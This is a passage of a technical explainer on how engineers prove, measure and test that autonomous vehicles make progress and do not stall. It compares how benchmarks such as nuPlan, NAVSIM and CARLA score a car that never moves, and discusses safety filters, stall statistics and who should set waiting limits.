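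The liveness shield also steered a simulated lunar lander to its landing pad. The lander had already learned to touch down safely, but not necessarily on the pad, so a safety shield would have had nothing to correct.

Neither test involved traffic. The method requires the possible moves in every state to be specified, and its guarantee covers only states from which the system can win the game. If the graph allows another vehicle to block the only road forever, the guarantee does not cover the car's state unless the designer adds an assumption that the other vehicle will leave.

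### Live but useless

In the basic liveness problem posed by Roohi and colleagues, at least one pattern of traffic must obey the driving rules under every permitted reaction delay. In the robust version, every pattern close to it must obey them too. Parked traffic can meet both requirements, so proving them does not prove that vehicles make progress. Roohi and colleagues therefore suggest the two extra conditions mentioned earlier.

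A guarantee that every car eventually passes every point on the road still allows rules that move only one car at a time. If ten cars take turns advancing 1 metre in 5 seconds, each car moves 1 metre every 50 seconds and needs about 83 minutes to travel 100 metres, which meets the guarantee but is too slow to be useful.

The second condition, that there are always later periods in which all cars move, rules out traffic in which cars only take turns moving. Traffic could still satisfy both conditions by moving together for one second every hour. Preventing this requires a minimum rate of progress, such as 100 metres every minute when the road is clear, for the same reason that the ranking argument needed a minimum step.

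Automatic tools may be unable to check a requirement even when it is stated correctly. Roohi and colleagues examined nine automatic verification tools and found that none could express even the basic problems in their study. For example, none supported reaction delays in the cars' motion or this kind of robustness.

### From the model to the road

A formal proof covers every run of a model, including runs nobody would think to test, but it cannot show that the model is realistic. Mitsch and colleagues make this point and describe how to turn their proofs into monitors that check safety on a real robot while it drives.

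A monitor has to check different assumptions for progress than for safety. If an obstacle exceeds its assumed maximum speed, a safety monitor should raise an alarm, because the robot may no longer be able to stop in time. If a van breaks down in the junction, it violates the assumed *minimum* speed, and the progress proof no longer applies. A safety monitor has no reason to raise an alarm in this case, because the robot brakes correctly and waits without breaking any safety rule.

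If the engineer assumes that the junction is clear for at least one 5-second cycle every two minutes, the car can detect when the assumption fails and look for another route. The car could never detect the failure of an assumption such as "the junction is always eventually clear", because no wait, however long, would disprove it. The two-minute assumption will sometimes fail in ordinary traffic, and the proof does not cover what the car does then. The engineer has to design that behaviour separately and prove it under assumptions that still hold when the junction stays blocked.

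## How is progress measured and traded against safety in tests?

A proof that a vehicle will make progress depends on assumptions about traffic, so engineers also have to test how often the vehicle gets stuck. Collision rates don't measure this, because a car that stays parked has no collisions, and its rate per kilometre is undefined because it has driven no distance.

Some tests also don't penalise a car for being hit while stopped. nuPlan, a simulation benchmark built from recorded human driving, counts only collisions that a good planner should have prevented, which excludes any that happen while the car is stopped. It would not count the collision in the earlier example, where the car braked fully and was then struck by a lorry.

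Other measures reveal a lack of progress, though each has a gap of its own.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result for a parked car | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips completed | Finished trips divided by started trips | 0% | A trip that takes five hours still counts |
| Distance against a reference driver | Distance along the route divided by the reference driver's distance in the same time | 0 | The reference driver may have been stuck too |
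| Time blocked | Time at rest although the car could have moved | The whole test | Somebody has to judge whether it could have moved |
| Deadlock rate | Encounters in which the vehicles stay stopped beyond a time limit, divided by all encounters | 100% if the others wait for it | It depends on the limit and misses livelocks |
| Filter intervention rate | Changed commands divided by proposed commands | 0%, which looks perfect | It does not measure movement |
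| Delay imposed on others | Other people's extra travel time compared with a run without the car | None in a parking bay, a lot in a traffic lane | The simulated traffic has to react |

The total delay to other vehicles grows with the square of the stop's length. If a car blocks a lane for T seconds and q vehicles arrive behind it per second, their total delay is about qT²/2 seconds, not counting the time the queue takes to clear. With one vehicle arriving every four seconds, a two-minute stop causes half an hour of total delay, and a four-minute stop causes two hours.

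### What a parked car scores

Most driving benchmarks combine safety and progress in one score. One way to compare these benchmarks is to look at how each would score a car that stands in its lane throughout the test, with nothing about to hit it, when a human driver would have covered 100 metres.

nuPlan simulates 15 seconds of driving and calculates

> progress ratio = min{ 1, max(car's progress, 0.1 m) / max(human's progress, 0.1 m) }

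nuPlan averages the ratio (weight 5) with time to collision (5), speed limit compliance (4) and comfort (2). The parked car's ratio is 0.001, but it gets full marks for everything else, so its average is 11/16, or 69 out of 100. A second check sets the whole score to zero if the ratio is below 0.2, so the parked car scores 0, while a car that creeps forward 21 metres passes and scores 75. If the human driver did not move either, for example in a traffic jam, the ratio is 0.1/0.1 and the parked car gets full marks.

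NAVSIM uses recordings from the same source but judges a single four-second plan. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define *ego progress* as the plan's progress divided by an estimate of the most progress that is safely possible, which a search over alternative plans supplies. This reference is stricter than a human driver who may have been dawdling. The benchmark discards low progress values, for instance where even the upper bound is below 5 metres. The first version's score is

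> no at-fault collision × stays on drivable area × (5 · progress + 5 · time to collision + 2 · comfort) / 12

According to *Driving on Registers* (2026), both versions of NAVSIM multiply penalties by a weighted average. The first version sets no minimum for progress, so a car that stays parked can score 7/12, or 58 out of 100. A baseline that drives straight at constant speed averages only 22 on the benchmark's training scenes.

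The second version adds penalties for driving in the wrong direction and running red lights. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the score's weights as 5 each for progress and time to collision, and 2 each for lane keeping and two kinds of comfort. The parked car now scores 11/16, or 69, because it gets full marks for lane keeping and comfort. The full test multiplies the first score by a weighted average of the scores in follow-up scenes, according to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026). If the car also scores 69 in those scenes, its final score is 47.

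The CARLA leaderboard, which runs longer routes in a simulated town, multiplies two numbers:

> driving score = percentage of route completed × 1 / (1 + Σ c · n)

Here n is the number of infractions of each kind and c is their severity, such as 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for hitting another vehicle. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the simulation ends a route if the car takes no action for 180 seconds. The parked car has completed 0% of its route by then, so it scores 0. It also scores 0 on the progress measure in Waymo's *waymax.metrics.route*, which compares the car's position along the route with the start and end of the recorded trip.

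| Score | Car that never moves |
|---|---|
| Collision rate | Perfect |
| nuPlan | 0 (69 without the minimum for progress) |
| NAVSIM, first version | 58 |
| NAVSIM, second version | 69 in the first stage, 47 after both |
| CARLA 2.1 | 0 |
| Waymax progress measure | 0 |

A test that gives zero to a car that never moves can still reward one that stops partway. CARLA found that entrants to its leaderboard scored higher by ending the simulation partway through the route, because the penalty for infractions grew exponentially. For example, if a car commits one infraction in every fifth of the route and each multiplies its score by 0.7, it scores 17 for finishing but 21 for stopping at 60%. CARLA changed the formula in March 2025, and with a severity of 0.7 per infraction, the same car now scores 22 for finishing and 19 for stopping at 60%.

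Stopping early can still give a higher score than continuing. A car that has driven 90% of its route without infractions and predicts that it will hit another vehicle in the last 10% scores 90 if it stops and 59 if it continues.

None of these benchmarks tests long waits well. A four-second plan or a 15-second simulation is too short to show a two-minute stop. *A Unified Candidate Set with Scene-Adaptive Refinement via Diffusion* (2026) notes that NAVSIM also filters out long stationary stretches as trivial. That makes sense for ranking planners, but a car stopped by a filter is in just this situation. Other road users in NAVSIM replay their recorded movements, so they cannot yield to the car or queue behind it.

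### The same planner with and without a filter

The clearest way to measure how much a filter reduces progress is to run the same planner with the filter on and off. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) did this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a simulated ball that a planner steers through a U-shaped maze. A block stands in a different place in each run and is visible only to the camera. When the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes.

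Each learned filter uses a *latent*, a short list of numbers that a neural network produces by compressing the camera images and the ball's motion. The researchers set every filter to accept about 2% of the dangerous actions in recorded data, so the filters differed mainly in the information they had.

| Filter works from | Goals reached | Stopped until time ran out | Filter braked at least once | Runs ending in a contact |
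|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 72% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| Exact positions from the simulator | 74% | 22% | 50% | 3% |
| The planner's own latent | 39% | 61% | 79% | 4% |
| A latent trained for planning and safety together | 32% | 68% | 81% | 1% |
| A separate latent trained only for safety | 72% | 22% | 57% | 7% |

The last column covers all 150 runs, and the other columns cover only the 109 in which the ball could reach its goal. The jointly trained filter had the fewest contacts, but it left the ball standing still in two thirds of the runs. The separate safety latent removed most of the contacts without reducing the number of goals reached. It had more contacts than the other two learned filters but let the ball move far more.

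The intervention rate would have been a poor guide here. The filter with exact positions braked at least once in half of the runs, yet the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter. (The difference between 72% and 74% is well within chance for 109 runs.)

Mootz and colleagues also varied how many dangerous actions the filters may accept.

| Dangerous actions accepted | Safe actions refused, planner's latent | Safe actions refused, separate safety latent |
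|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4% |
| 5% | 20% | 11% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 0.5% | 56% | 25% |
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |

The two filters look equally good at the most lenient setting, so a test at that setting alone would have missed the difference between them. At the strictest setting, the filter that cannot detect the block rejects two thirds of all safe actions. Better information therefore lets a filter use a strict margin while rejecting fewer safe actions. However, these rejection rates were measured on random actions, and the guarantee on accepting dangerous actions does not yet cover the actions a planner would choose.

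Tests in simulated traffic show a similar pattern. *PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) adds a control barrier function (CBF) filter to a learned planner on nuPlan. While the planner is still refining its path, the filter changes the car's speed but not its steering. In 68 scenarios chosen because the unfiltered planner always collided, the filter cut the collision rate to about 10%. Choosing scenarios this way exaggerates the filter's benefit, but the nuPlan score also rose from 83 to 88 on a broader set and from 69 to 78 on a hard one.

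In the 68 collision scenarios, Ku and Lyu also applied the filter to every nearby vehicle, not just those on a possible collision course. The score fell from 59 to 47, which they attribute to needless caution, for example about cars in the oncoming lane. The collision rate rose by about one scenario in 68.

Caution sometimes prevents collisions. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) tests a layer that corrects a learned planner's paths. When the researchers removed the term that favours progress, the car completed 15 of 36 routes instead of 22, and its average speed fell from 2.4 to 1.6 metres per second. It also had fewer collisions, both in total and per kilometre. Removing a geometric safety test instead raised collisions from 10 to 17 but barely changed the distance driven.

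### How many trips rule out a stall?

Suppose a company completes 3,000 test trips without a stall. If each trip stalls independently with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 1 in 1,000

Even a stall rate of 1 in 1,000 rides would allow about 400 stalls a week across the more than 400,000 weekly rides that Waymo has reported. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 trips are too few to show that.

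The company needs 300,000 trips without a stall to show, with the same confidence, that a service with 500,000 weekly trips has at most five stalls a week. Showing at most one stall a week takes 1.5 million such trips, or three weeks of the entire service. A single stall during the test raises the number of trips needed by more than half.

### Faults that stop the whole fleet

The calculation assumes that trip outcomes are independent. That assumption fails for a network fault or a power cut, which can stop many cars at once, as happened in Wuhan and San Francisco. A fleet that gives 400,000 rides a week completes 3,000 trips in about an hour and a quarter. If the network works during that time, all 3,000 trips succeed, but they are closer to one test of the network than to 3,000 separate tests.

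For such faults, the length of the test matters more than the number of trips. If they occur at random and none occurs in T years, the 95% upper bound on their rate is about 3/T per year. Showing that they occur less than once a year therefore takes about three years without a fault, however many cars are tested. The software could change many times in that period.

An average stall rate does not reveal faults that stop many cars at once either, because 1,000 cars stopping together every two weeks gives the same average as 500 separate stalls a week. Testers who do not want to wait for such a fault have to cause it deliberately, in a simulation or on a closed course.

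### A minimal test plan

The plan needs at least four situations that ordinary test drives rarely contain.

| Situation | Set-up | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric encounter | Two cars, then four, with identical software, distances and speeds | Time until the last car has cleared the junction |
| Long wait | Oncoming traffic with no sufficient gap for ten minutes, then a parked van that never leaves | Time until the car turns, passes or takes another route |
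| Failed traffic lights | A row of dark junctions, with and without human drivers | Waiting time at each junction and requests for help |
| Lost remote contact | No answer for 30 minutes, first for one car and then for the whole fleet | Time until each car is out of the traffic lane |

Four rules make the results usable.

1. The testers fix the acceptable waiting time and the number of runs before they start. A stop of 150 seconds exceeds California's two-minute limit but not CARLA's three-minute one, so a company that chose its limit afterwards could choose whether it had a stall.
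2. They run each situation with the filter on and, in simulation, with it off and at several margins. They log both the proposed and the executed commands, so that vetoes can be identified.
3. They publish collisions, near misses, completed trips and waiting times from the same runs. *AUGUstus* (2026) does this on a small scale for a driving model. Its score for avoiding collisions rises from 98.8 to 99.0 and its progress score from 83.5 to 84.2, which supports the paper's claim that the gain in safety did not come from stopping.
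4. They count unfinished runs as failures and report the longest waits. If 99 cars wait 10 seconds and one waits 40 minutes, the average is a harmless-looking 34 seconds.

If testers run a situation 300 times without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. This bound applies only to the situation as they built it. The runs also have to vary in ways that matter, such as timing and the behaviour of other drivers, because repeating a deterministic simulation gives the same result every time.

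### Who should set the waiting limit?

A company has a reason to set a long limit on how long its car may stay stopped, since much of the harm from a long stop falls on the drivers behind the car or on a patient waiting for an ambulance. A public authority is therefore better placed to set the limit, after hearing from emergency services and transport operators. The company can explain what is technically possible and how a shorter limit would affect its safety margins.

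No single time limit will suit every place. Stopping for thirty seconds across a fire station exit may be too long, while stopping for ten minutes in a parking bay harms only the passenger. The limit must also specify a minimum movement, such as leaving the junction, as in a proof of progress.

Engineers may object that any such progress target encourages smaller safety margins. If a car fails its test after two minutes, the easiest fix may be to let it accept a smaller gap in traffic.

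*RefineDrive* (2026) provides some evidence for this worry. When researchers trained a driving model directly on the NAVSIM score, its progress rose from 82.0 to 87.2, but its score for avoiding at-fault collisions fell from 98.7 to 98.2 and its time-to-collision score fell from 95.9 to 94.9. With the weights given above, the changes in progress and time to collision add about 1.8 points to the overall score, while the extra collisions subtract only about half a point. The training thus raised the overall score even though it made the driving more dangerous.

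The researchers then used a reward that puts safety first. Progress again reached 87.2, but both safety scores stayed at their original values. The plans covered only four seconds, so the result does not show that the same is possible in a two-minute standoff. It does suggest that safety should be a separate requirement that no amount of progress can offset.

A company can also shorten waits without changing the safety margins, for example by using better sensors, choosing another route or adding remote staff. If the car has no safe movement available when the time limit expires, it should stay where it is and the testers should record a failure. The authority must then allow some failures, because engineers could meet a target of zero only by letting the car move when it is unsafe.
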